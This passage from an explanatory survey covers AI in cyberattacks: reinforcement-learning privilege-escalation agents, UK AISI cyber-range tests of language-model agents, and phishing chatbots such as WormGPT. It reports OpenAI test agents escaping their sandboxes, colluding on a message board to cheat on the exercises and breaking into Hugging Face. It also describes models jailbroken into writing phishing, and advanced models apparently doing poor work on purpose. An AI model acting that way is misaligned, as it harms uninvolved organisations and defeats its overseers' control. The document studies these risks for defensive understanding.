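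The agent still chose sensible actions on real Windows, but these workarounds mean that it wasn't a finished attack tool. In *PenGym*, which describes a system for training agents on real machines in a cyber range, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues likewise warn that translating simulated actions such as privilege escalation into real ones "is not trivial". The Windows 7 study belongs to the second stage of demonstration, because its target was a laboratory machine that the researchers had made vulnerable.

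The agent faced light defences. The first tests ran with only Windows Defender, which on Windows 7 did little more than look for spyware. A standard antivirus program recognised the agent's ready-made malicious files, but many of the attacks still worked because they didn't depend on those files. The researchers didn't test the agent against systems that watch for suspicious behaviour. Such a system might well have noticed the agent, because the agent checked the permissions of every service it found instead of picking a few.

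### Human knowledge in the agent

The researchers supplied most of the agent's knowledge of Windows. They chose the twelve weaknesses and designed actions that could exploit them. They also wrote a program that turned the output of each command into answers to questions they considered relevant, such as whether a user could modify a certain file. Each answer was yes, no or, in many cases, unknown.

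Another part of the program filled in the details of each action, so the agent didn't have to name a folder or write a command. If the agent chose to check folder permissions, the program checked every folder on its list. The malicious files came from an existing toolkit or from code that the researchers provided.

That left the agent to learn which check to run next and when it had enough information to attack. These choices take some skill because the right next step depends on earlier results. But the people who could design the actions could also write good rules for using them, so learning saved little human work in this experiment.

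Kujanpää and colleagues acknowledge that a script with suitable logic could do what their agent did. They expected reinforcement learning to become more useful as the number of weaknesses grew, because the script's rules would become harder to write. They also thought an agent might learn to avoid actions that set off alarms, and that its attacks would vary more than a script's. The study didn't test the first two expectations. It offers some support for the third, because picking actions by probability made the attacks less predictable. Doing so added only 0.6 actions on average.

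Testing also used the same twelve kinds of weakness as training. The machines were new to the agent, so it hadn't simply memorised one sequence of actions, but the results don't show that it could exploit any other kind of weakness. It probably couldn't if the attack needed an action outside the 38. The researchers thought that finding unknown weaknesses would require smaller, more basic actions, training on real systems and a great deal of computation.

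### Why so few researchers had tried

Kujanpää and colleagues found few studies of reinforcement learning for attacks, even though the method was progressing rapidly and the public feared its misuse. They thought this was most likely because the problem is extremely hard, for three reasons.

A complete attack is usually a long chain of steps that depend on each other. If an agent had to pick the right one of 38 actions ten times in a row, random choices would succeed about once in 6 quadrillion attempts. The Windows task was far easier because the agent could take useless actions between the useful ones and still succeed.

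Another difficulty is that an agent that writes its own commands has a practically unlimited set of possible actions. The 38 actions removed this difficulty, but they also limited the agent to attacks the researchers had thought of.

The third is that an attack is hard even to state as a learning problem, because someone has to decide what the agent can observe, what it can do and what counts as success. Success was easy to define here, but describing a Windows machine took thousands of variables.

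Earlier researchers had therefore chosen smaller tasks. DeepExploit, a 2018 program, learned to use known exploits to gain first access to a machine, and could often do so in one step. *Automating post-exploitation with deep reinforcement learning* (Maeda and Mimura, 2021) describes an agent trained to spread through a Windows network by choosing among the ready-made modules of an existing attack toolkit. In a test network, the agent gained administrator rights on the domain controller, the server that manages a network's accounts.

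Kujanpää and colleagues considered their task significantly harder than either of these. Maeda and Mimura described the agent's situation with only ten variables, and their training machines varied less. But their agent moved between machines, while the Windows 7 agent stayed on one.

Privilege escalation is still a small research topic, even though many attack agents now use language models. A 2026 review of such agents, *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, lists three papers on privilege escalation and 17 on reconnaissance, the search for machines and possible ways in.

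### Attack data for defenders, and the code withheld

The stated purpose of the Windows 7 agent was defensive. Software that learns to detect intrusions needs many recordings of attacks, and realistic ones are scarce. An agent that attacks on demand could produce them and automate some of the routine work in a penetration test.

Kujanpää and colleagues didn't train a detector on the agent's attacks, so they didn't prove this benefit. A detector trained this way might learn the patterns of one agent, such as its fixed opening move, and miss an intruder who worked differently.

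The researchers did not release their code because it could be dangerous if misused. The paper describes the design in detail and includes some example commands, which they say anyone could find in public sources. Withholding the code kept a ready-made tool from people with little skill, but probably did little to stop an expert. It also made the results harder for other researchers to check.

The immediate danger seems to have been small. In *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2022), a report for a Finnish government agency, Aksela, Marchal and colleagues at WithSecure judged that AI did not yet significantly improve privilege escalation. They noted, among other obstacles, that trial and error on a victim's machine would probably raise an alarm or break something. Training elsewhere avoids this, but *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports that trained attack agents often do poorly on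 unfamiliar real systems.

### Later agents for the same task

*Raijū* (Pham, Do Hoang and colleagues, 2023) cited the Windows 7 study and extended its approach to Linux and to moving between machines. Like Maeda and Mimura's agents, the *Raijū* agents chose from existing attack modules, and they still depended on people to prepare the list. More than 84 per cent of the *Raijū* agents' attacks succeeded with fewer than 55 steps.

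Language models can write their own commands, so they don't need such a list. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model for privilege escalation on Linux. They first trained it to imitate a larger model's successful attacks, then used reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded success. They tested it ten times on each of twelve scenarios, allowing 20 rounds of commands per attempt. Its success rate rose from 40.8 per cent to 79.2 per cent after imitation and 93.3 per cent after reinforcement learning.

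Unlike the 2021 study, this one left one kind of weakness out of training. The model succeeded in only two of ten attempts against that kind, though it never failed on the other eleven scenarios. This suggests that testing an agent on familiar kinds of weakness, as the Windows 7 test did, can greatly overstate how well it would handle a new kind.

Reinforcement-learning agents without a language model can still fail to escalate their privileges. *No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a simulated network of 1,010 machines, such agents succeeded in at most 3.5 per cent of attempts, while the best language-model agent succeeded in 91 per cent.

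Normann and colleagues released their code, data and trained model. They argued that the model used only documented weaknesses and that publication would help others verify the work and study defences. Keeping the material secret would also have denied attackers less than it would have in 2021, because Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model with no special training for the task, succeeded in all 120 attempts.

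## Language-model attack agents in the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests

In their survey of offensive AI, first published in 2021 and revised in 2023, Mirsky and colleagues judged that AI could not yet carry out an attack unsupervised. This fits the agents of that period. The agents in CyberBattleSim and NASim attacked abstract networks, and the Windows 7 agent relied on people for every action it could take.

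By the end of 2026 the judgement no longer held. Without human help, general-purpose language models had taken over a practice network set up to resist attack. The network belonged to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading AI models before and after release. Other language models had broken into a real company that nobody had told them to attack.

### Commands instead of a fixed list of actions

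An agent built on a language model works in a loop. The model receives a goal in ordinary English and writes a command. A surrounding program, often called a scaffold or harness, runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads. The model then writes the next command. This continues until the model reaches the goal or uses up its budget, which AISI measures in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

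In reinforcement-learning terms, the text so far is the state and the next command is the action. Unlike the Windows 7 agent, a language model doesn't need a fixed list of actions or a separate program to interpret results. If a tool stops with an error message, the model can read the message and correct the command, or write a small program to do the job instead.

Kujanpää and colleagues pointed out that this freedom is an obstacle for an agent that starts by acting at random. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, including manuals and computer code, so its first attempts are often sensible. Some of them succeed, and reinforcement learning can make those choices more likely.

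Long chains of steps remain difficult for agents. If an attack has 32 steps and one failure ends it, an agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish about 3 per cent of its attacks. With per-step reliability of 95 per cent it will finish about 19 per cent, and with 99 per cent about 72 per cent. Real agents can often retry a step, so their chances are better than this, but a modest gain in reliability can still produce a sudden jump in completed attacks.

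### How much security training contributes

Developers use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that has to pass a set of tests. Security exercises such as capture-the-flag also suit this kind of training. The player exploits a weakness in a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, called the flag, and a program can check whether the player's answer matches it.

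The companies that make the leading models have published little about how much of this practice their models get, or how much worse the models would be without it. The best evidence comes from much smaller models. Normann and colleagues found that imitating a larger model raised a small model's success rate by more percentage points than the reinforcement learning that followed, but each stage eliminated about two-thirds of the remaining failures.

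A large model has less to gain from such training, since Claude Opus 4.7 had a perfect score on the same tasks without special preparation. AISI has also warned that attack skills are emerging from general improvements in AI, according to gentic.news. This is plausible, because an agent that programs well and recovers from its mistakes over a long task has many of the skills needed for a break-in. If AISI is right, leaving security exercises out of training would not keep a model from becoming a capable attacker. A proper test would require training the same large model with and without the exercises, which is expensive.

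### The Last Ones

AISI began tracking language models' cyber skills in 2023, mostly by asking chatbots questions. It later used capture-the-flag exercises, and no model could complete an expert-level one before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

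Each exercise tests only a few skills, while a real attack may involve dozens of steps on many machines. AISI therefore built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The intruder starts with initial access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take full control of it, using weaknesses that the builders planted. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

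Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and gentic.news reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models with any confidence. If two models were equally good, a gap as wide as three successes against six would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The average number of steps completed is more informative, because an attempt that fails at step 30 counts for more than one that fails at step 3.

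The token budget also affected the scores. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

The first version of Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed both ranges.

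AISI concluded from the April tests only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. Like NASim, the ranges had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it would need ranges with proper defences, because ranges without them would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

### Zero Energy

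Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, was the hardest of the new ranges. AISI spent five months on it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no planted route. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it was meant to test whether a model could find and exploit an unintended one.

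A success on Zero Energy is more informative than a failure, because a model that fails may have missed a way in, or there may have been none to find. When a model fails on a range with a planted route, its testers know that it missed something.

AISI tested three OpenAI models and told them only their goal, which was to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. It published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs in the table come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

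| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin (2026) used this time in the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median is a better guide to what an attack would normally cost. Some reports also compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one, and doesn't show how long human attackers would take.

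GPT-6.2 Astra might still fail sometimes despite succeeding in all twelve attempts, since a model with a true success rate of 80 per cent would get the same score about 7 per cent of the time. Even so, the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, in July, is far too large to be due to chance. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so the test may exaggerate how suddenly the ability appeared.

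The two Astra models also worked in a way AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses about how the network behaved, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI called this "original and experimental security research."

Language-model agents partly match what Kujanpää and colleagues expected an agent to need for finding unknown weaknesses. A model that writes its own commands has the more basic actions they had in mind, and it uses a lot of computation. GPT-6.2 Astra processed 73.1 million tokens in its median run.

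### The conditions of the test

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit what the models will do for an attacker. The results therefore show what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, not what a member of the public could get from GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-launch version, and that the released model had tighter limits on higher-risk security work. Approved security professionals can apply for a version that refuses less.

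The range had automatic protection software but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. A team would have had about 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra in its median run, and nearly two days to notice GPT-6 Astra. In a real company, someone might have disconnected the affected machines long before the attack ended.

Other tests suggest that this omission matters. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 100 per cent of its exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, which the range didn't test, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51 per cent. Astra was barely better at evasion even though it solved Zero Energy in every completed run and Sol never solved it.

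A mistake in setting up the network also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively began like an intruder who already had a foothold. The results are therefore better evidence that the models can spread through a company's network than that they can get into it from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

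Zero Energy was also easier to attack than many real networks in smaller ways. One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly on virtual machines inside other virtual machines, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 notes that a small network has fewer ways in but also less for an intruder to search, so its size could have helped or hindered the models.

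The models also had no internet access and no human help, which made the task harder. Better supporting software, a larger budget or an expert's guidance might have improved the results, which AISI describes as "a floor, not a ceiling".

Irregular's evaluation seems to contradict AISI's on one point. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but recorded no successful attacks on "fully hardened" ones. The two organisations used different targets, and "hardened" has no standard measure. Zero Energy's lack of a security team and the extra access may explain part of the difference.

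The meaning of "hardened" also matters for how OpenAI classifies its models. A model reaches the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. One is finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. The other is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second condition, and AISI said its results supported OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models at the Critical level. Someone who thinks a target needs active defenders to count as hardened could reasonably disagree.

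In response to the results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI changes the risks for every organisation. The tests belong to the second stage of demonstration because the targets were machines in a cyber range, but language models had already attacked real organisations by then.

### An espionage campaign with people in charge

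In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group of hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US government contractor Booz Allen, calls the attacks the first large-scale espionage campaign "conducted almost entirely by AI".

Anthropic reported that people still made the most important decisions. They chose the targets and built the system that directed the model. They also approved the main steps, such as moving from gathering information to breaking in, and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the total work.

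That percentage is a poor measure of the model's independence. Choosing a victim may take a minute and searching the victim's network several days, but the choice determines who gets hurt. The model also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret it had discovered, and people had to catch these errors.

The campaign reached the fourth stage, use against real targets without permission. It shows that well-resourced attackers found a language model useful enough to build an operation around. This doesn't contradict Mirsky and colleagues, because people supervised the attacks. It's hard to know how much the model helped. A state-sponsored group could presumably have attacked the same organisations without it, but would have needed more people or more time.

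### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, although no person had chosen it as a target.

According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult set of security exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems, but about 1,200 agents communicated through a message board that one of them had created. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some assigned jobs to others.

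*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The agents used the board to help each other cheat on the exercises. According to Greenblatt (2026), they had a method that worked on every exercise within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the results.

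About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim seemed to be learning how the exercises were scored. These agents could reach real computers, whereas a badly chosen reward in the NASim simulator produces a useless agent at worst.

People decided that the agents should practise attacks, chose the exercises and supplied the computing power. They did not order the break-in, and OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). The break-in is much stronger evidence than the espionage campaign against the judgement of Mirsky and colleagues, because the agents chose a real target, organised the work and carried it out over several days without supervision.

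The break-in involved hundreds of agents and computing power that few criminals could afford, although Booz Allen describes it as the work of "an AI model" acting independently. It doesn't establish that one agent could have done the same. The AISI tests are better evidence of what a single run can achieve for a known price, although on an easier kind of target. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came later, and OpenAI says that Astra played no part in the break-in.

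An agent that attacks without instructions is not necessarily useful to criminals. A gang wants access to a particular company or its money, and agents that go off course to improve their test scores might never provide it. The break-in is therefore more alarming as a failure of control than as an example for organised crime to follow.

The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose which period they would examine and removed some information from the published report. The researchers say none of the removed information was important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI's own report covers the events before and after that period, but it is the company's account of its own mistakes.

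The Hugging Face case was one of several. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means. Such cases are awkward to classify under the four stages because the tests were authorised, but the owners of the systems had not agreed to take part. An attack that reached those systems therefore belongs to the fourth stage, even if nobody intended it.

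### Attacks in autumn 2026

According to Martin, no large rise in cyberattacks had followed these advances by September 2026. But Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, because defenders could not yet use it as freely.

Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several industries had described attacks that used agent software built for authorised testing. The attackers combined this software with cheap models that anyone can download, or with commercial models, using access bought from illegal resellers. Safeguards on the newest commercial models do little to stop someone who uses a different model.

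The attacks were less inventive than those on Zero Energy. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and let attackers try more targets. For an organisation that has put off routine updates, these changes may matter more than whether a model can do original research, because the organisation has less time to fix a known weakness before someone finds it.

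## WormGPT and other chatbots used to write phishing messages

Language models, which the agents in AISI's tests used to write computer commands, can also write phishing messages. By 2023, criminals were paying for chatbots advertised as writing these messages without refusing. Researchers had been trying to automate phishing with neural networks for several years before that.

### SNAP_R and DeepPhish

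*Weaponizing data science for social engineering* (Seymour and Tully, 2016) presented SNAP_R, a program that wrote phishing posts for Twitter. It looked for users who seemed valuable or easy to fool, took a topic from each user's recent posts, and sent them a message with a link at the hour when they usually posted most.

The program could generate text with either a Markov model or a recurrent neural network, an older design than today's language models. The Markov model chose each word based on the one before it, so its sentences often turned into nonsense. The recurrent network could also take earlier words into account. Seymour and Tully trained theirs on phishing messages, Reddit posts and tweets. Twitter suited the program's crude text because posts were short and readers were used to broken English.

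Seymour and Tully reported a success rate of between 30 and 66 per cent in tests on 90 users. They compared this with 45 per cent for spear phishing by hand, but that figure came from a different study with different people. No similar group received posts written by a human, so the test doesn't show that the program wrote as well as a person. Seymour and Tully also don't mention asking the users' permission, so it is hard to tell whether the test belongs to the third or fourth stage of demonstration.

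DeepPhish, from 2018, is often mentioned alongside SNAP_R, but it generated web addresses, not messages. In *DeepPhish Simulating Malicious AI*, Correa Bahnsen describes how a team at the security company Cyxtera trained a neural network on addresses used by two criminal groups. The share of addresses that got past the team's own detector rose from 0.69 to 20.9 per cent for one group and from 4.91 to 36.28 per cent for the other. The starting figures correspond to about seven addresses out of 1,009 and five out of 102.

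SecurityWeek's *DeepPhish Project Shows Malicious AI is Not as Dangerous as Feared* described the first result as a 3,000 per cent increase in the gang's effectiveness at fraud. But the experiment involved no victims, and the team then reduced DeepPhish's success by retraining the detector.

Correa Bahnsen told SecurityWeek that only an organisation with vast resources could use machine learning for spear phishing, because the data was difficult to label. Language models removed that obstacle because they learn to write without hand-labelled examples and their developers have already paid for the training.

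### What a language model changes

With a chatbot, a phisher who writes poor English can send messages in fluent English or Finnish. Clumsy wording used to be a useful warning sign, and it also limited which countries a gang could target.

The cost of phishing messages may matter more than their quality. Suppose a gang pays someone $5 to research and write each personal message, and one message in 100 earns $400. Sending 1,000 messages costs $5,000 and brings in $4,000, a loss of $1,000. If a model does the work for 5 cents a message, the same campaign costs $50 and makes $3,950 in profit, even though the messages are no more convincing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) estimated that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. The researchers calculated this figure rather than taking it from any gang's accounts.

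Models can also word the same request in thousands of ways. Many filters look for text from known attacks, so they may catch one version and miss the rest. But a filter can also check the sender and the link, so *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) overstates the problem when it calls the new variants undetectable.

A chatbot can also reply when the victim writes back. Some frauds depend on building trust over days or weeks, which used to require a person to write to each victim. Heiding and Lermen consider this ability to keep up a conversation perhaps more worrying than the ability to write a single email.

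### WormGPT

WormGPT appeared on the website Hack Forums in mid-2023. Its seller advertised it as an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff". It became famous that July through a post Daniel Kelley wrote for SlashNext, an email security company. The post, which Security Boulevard republished as *WormGPT* (2023), describes how SlashNext asked the chatbot to write an email pressing an account manager to pay a false invoice. Kelley called the result "remarkably persuasive".

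The post described only that one email. SlashNext didn't report sending it to anyone or comparing it with an email from ChatGPT or a human. When Krebs on Security (2023) reproduced it, two readers commented that it was an obvious fake.

Krebs on Security also interviewed the maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. In *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues later studied WormGPT as part of the market in criminal chatbots. The table compares claims by the maker and on the sales website with what others found.

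| Claim | Evidence from others |
|---|---|
| WormGPT ran on GPT-J, a language model from 2021, with a very large added dataset. | SlashNext also named GPT-J, but the maker kept the data secret. |
| About 200 customers had paid by August 2023. | Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments, worth $28,325, to two cryptocurrency addresses between July and September. |
| Buyers would receive access automatically after paying. | Lin and colleagues paid and never received it. Other buyers complained of the same thing. |
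| It would help with anything illegal. | The maker later told Krebs on Security that it blocked several subjects, including financial crime. |

People paid for WormGPT, so there was demand, but some of them may never have received a working product. There is also no good evidence that WormGPT's emails fooled anyone. Its maker admitted that, apart from its data, WormGPT had "no difference from any other uncensored AI".

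According to Information Security Buzz, WormGPT shut down in August 2023 after Krebs on Security exposed its maker. Lin and colleagues recorded payments until 12 September, and WormGPT's sales website was still online in June 2024.

### The successors

Lin and colleagues found 14 such services for sale in 2023 and obtained nine of them. They identified the language model behind seven of these. Six used models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the seventh used a freely available model without safety restrictions. Some sellers had added hidden instructions to get round a model's refusals, while others used older models that refused few requests.

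These sellers were therefore mostly reselling other companies' technology, and three services stopped working when OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024. Only four of the nine were still available by March. Information Security Buzz reports that later products using the WormGPT name ran on the mainstream models Grok and Mixtral.

Price was a poor guide to quality, as one of the more expensive services did badly at everything the researchers tried and cheaper ones did better. Lin and colleagues then showed 83 people a mix of genuine emails, phishing emails written by the services and phishing emails from before ChatGPT. The participants recognised 78 per cent of the services' emails as phishing, compared with 69 per cent of the older phishing emails.

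The services' emails mostly made urgent demands for money or account details, and participants often gave this as their reason for suspicion. The older emails more often invited the reader to get in touch or open a document. The researchers took their prompts from the sellers' advertisements, so a more skilful user might have got better emails. The participants were also suspicious in general, and judged more than a third of the genuine emails to be phishing. They saw no sender addresses or links, which people often use to spot a fake.

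### Why ordinary chatbots refuse some requests

The companies behind mainstream chatbots forbid their use for fraud. In a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025), Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, described three layers of protection. A filter checks the request before it reaches the model, the model is trained to refuse harmful requests, and another filter checks the answer.

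Each layer can be too lax, which helps criminals, or too strict, which turns away companies that want to train their staff to spot phishing and may send them to a less restrictive competitor. Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. For *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), researchers generated about 300 emails to test a phishing detector but could use only 88, partly because the chatbots' safeguards had made many of the others unconvincing.

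Refusals are also inconsistent. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request and then grant the same one in a new conversation a few minutes later. Reuters saw this several times. A model that refuses 90 per cent of the time has about a 65 per cent chance of complying at least once in ten independent attempts.

The hardest requests for a chatbot to refuse are for ordinary business emails, such as a notice that a supplier has changed its bank details. Whether the notice is fraudulent depends on who sends it and who owns the account, and the chatbot usually can't check either. The email may not contain a suspicious link. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports that conversational attacks, which ask the reader to reply or carry out a routine task, made up 18 per cent of the malicious emails identified in 2025.

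Copying a website raises the same difficulty, since web designers do it for legitimate reasons. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026) asked 40 models to copy a real site and gave them a false but innocent reason. None refused outright, though many failed to produce a working copy. The researchers suggest that some of the more advanced models may have recognised the danger and done poor work on purpose.

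Developers can catch some of the phishing requests that their models fail to refuse by watching how an account behaves over time. One payment reminder is unremarkable, but hundreds in the names of unrelated companies would be suspicious. OpenAI told Reuters that its investigators look for abuse and cut off the users responsible. Developers can't monitor or cut off a criminal who has downloaded a model and runs it privately.

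### The Reuters test

In 2025, Reuters journalists tested whether six mainstream chatbots would help defraud older people. The chatbots mostly refused when the purpose was obvious, but all six wrote deceptive emails after mild persuasion or a simple excuse. Google said it had retrained its chatbot, Gemini, after hearing the results.

The journalists then worked with Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, to test nine of the emails on people. They chose these nine, written by five of the chatbots, as the most convincing of several dozen. The recipients were 108 volunteers from two organisations for older people in California, who had agreed to take part in a study about emails. Anyone who clicked a link saw a page explaining the study.

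In their academic account, Heiding and Lermen report that 12 of the 108 volunteers (11 per cent) clicked. With so few people, the true rate for similar volunteers could plausibly be between about 6 and 18 per cent. They call the 12 "compromised", but none of them lost money or handed over bank details.

The study shows that chatbot-written emails can get older people to click, but not that they work better than emails criminals write themselves, because no comparison group received human-written emails. Reuters mentioned that 5.8 per cent of test emails sent by clients of the security company Proofpoint had fooled employees. The study's 11 per cent is instead a share of people, most of whom received more than one email. The volunteers received 268 emails, so the equivalent rate is 12 out of 268, or 4.5 per cent. Even these two rates are not directly comparable, because they come from different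 emails and very different groups of people.

Choosing the most convincing emails probably raised the number of clicks, although a criminal would do the same. But the volunteers knew they were in a study and received several messages within a few days, which may have made them more careful. The results also can't be used to rank the chatbots, because each one's emails used different stories.

The test belongs to the third stage, an authorised trial on real people. The missing comparison needs a much larger experiment, such as the one in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which had 7,700 participants.

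### Evidence of criminal use

Criminals use chatbots for fraud, so this use has reached the fourth stage. Some of the most direct evidence comes from three former forced labourers at scam compounds in Southeast Asia, who told Reuters that they had routinely used ChatGPT to translate messages, play roles and suggest answers to victims' questions. Three accounts can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that a criminal operation may have little need for a product like WormGPT when an ordinary chatbot will do.

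Anthropic told Reuters that it had caught and banned scammers trying to use its Claude model for phishing. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said that people used Claude to make their messages more believable and that AI was increasingly present at every step of a fraud. Heiding and Lermen cite an OpenAI report of more than 40 malicious networks disrupted, though that total isn't limited to phishing. Developers can see what criminals among their own customers ask for, but they don't see those using other companies' models and don't usually learn whether a victim paid.

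The FBI warned in December 2024 that criminals were using generative AI to commit fraud on a larger scale. It also reported that phishing complaints from Americans aged 60 and over had risen more than eightfold that year. In 2025, the North American bank BMO was blocking 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails a month, and the head of its cyberfraud unit was convinced that AI was involved. Both figures fit the FBI's warning, but neither shows how many of the phishing messages chatbots wrote, if any.

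The best measurement comes from researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, who worked with the security company Barracuda to examine unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, calls the work the first academic study to quantify AI's role in spam and phishing. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by the end of that period AI had written 51 per cent of the spam but only 14 per cent of business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee for a payment.

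The 51 per cent figure covers all spam, which includes unwanted advertising as well as phishing, so the lower figure is more relevant to targeted fraud. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than the others, but were no more urgent. Some were reworded copies of the same message, as if the senders were testing which version worked best. Attackers therefore seemed to be using AI to improve their usual emails and produce more versions of them, rather than to invent new kinds of deception.

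In August 2026, *Ask a security trainer*, Freedom of the Press Foundation's advice column for journalists, reported "mounting signals" that a significant proportion of phishing attacks used AI. This is a trainer's judgement, less exact than the 2025 figures, and the proportion could be well above or below them.

### Why the share is hard to measure

An email carries no reliable mark of who or what wrote it, so researchers have to rely on programs that recognise the style of AI text. These make mistakes in both directions. If *s* is the true share of AI-written emails, the share that the detector flags is

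flagged share = *s* × *t* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

where *t* is the fraction of AI-written emails it catches and *f* is the fraction of human-written emails it flags by mistake.

The Columbia and Chicago team estimated *f*, the share of human-written emails that the detector wrongly flags, using emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They assumed that people had written these emails, so any flags were probably mistakes. The estimate is less reliable for later years if people start to write more like chatbots.

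*t* is harder to find, because nobody has a collection of criminals' emails reliably labelled as AI-written. Suppose a detector flags 30 per cent of emails and *f* is 2 per cent. The true share of AI-written emails is about 32 per cent if the detector catches 90 per cent of them, but about 58 per cent if it catches only half. Researchers can test a detector on emails they generate themselves, but criminals may use other models or edit the text.

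A person may also write an email and ask a chatbot to translate it or correct the grammar, and researchers have to decide whether to count that email as AI-written.

The result also depends on which emails are counted. Barracuda's collection came from its own customers, mostly in countries where English is widely spoken. A security company can count only the attacks it detects, so any messages that AI helped to get past the filters would be missing. Counting emails also gives more weight to gangs that send a lot of them. If one gang used a chatbot to send 10,000 variants and 100 other gangs each wrote 50 emails by hand, two-thirds of the emails would be written with AI, but only about 1 per cent of the gangs would be using it.

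## The 2026 field experiment on personalised phishing

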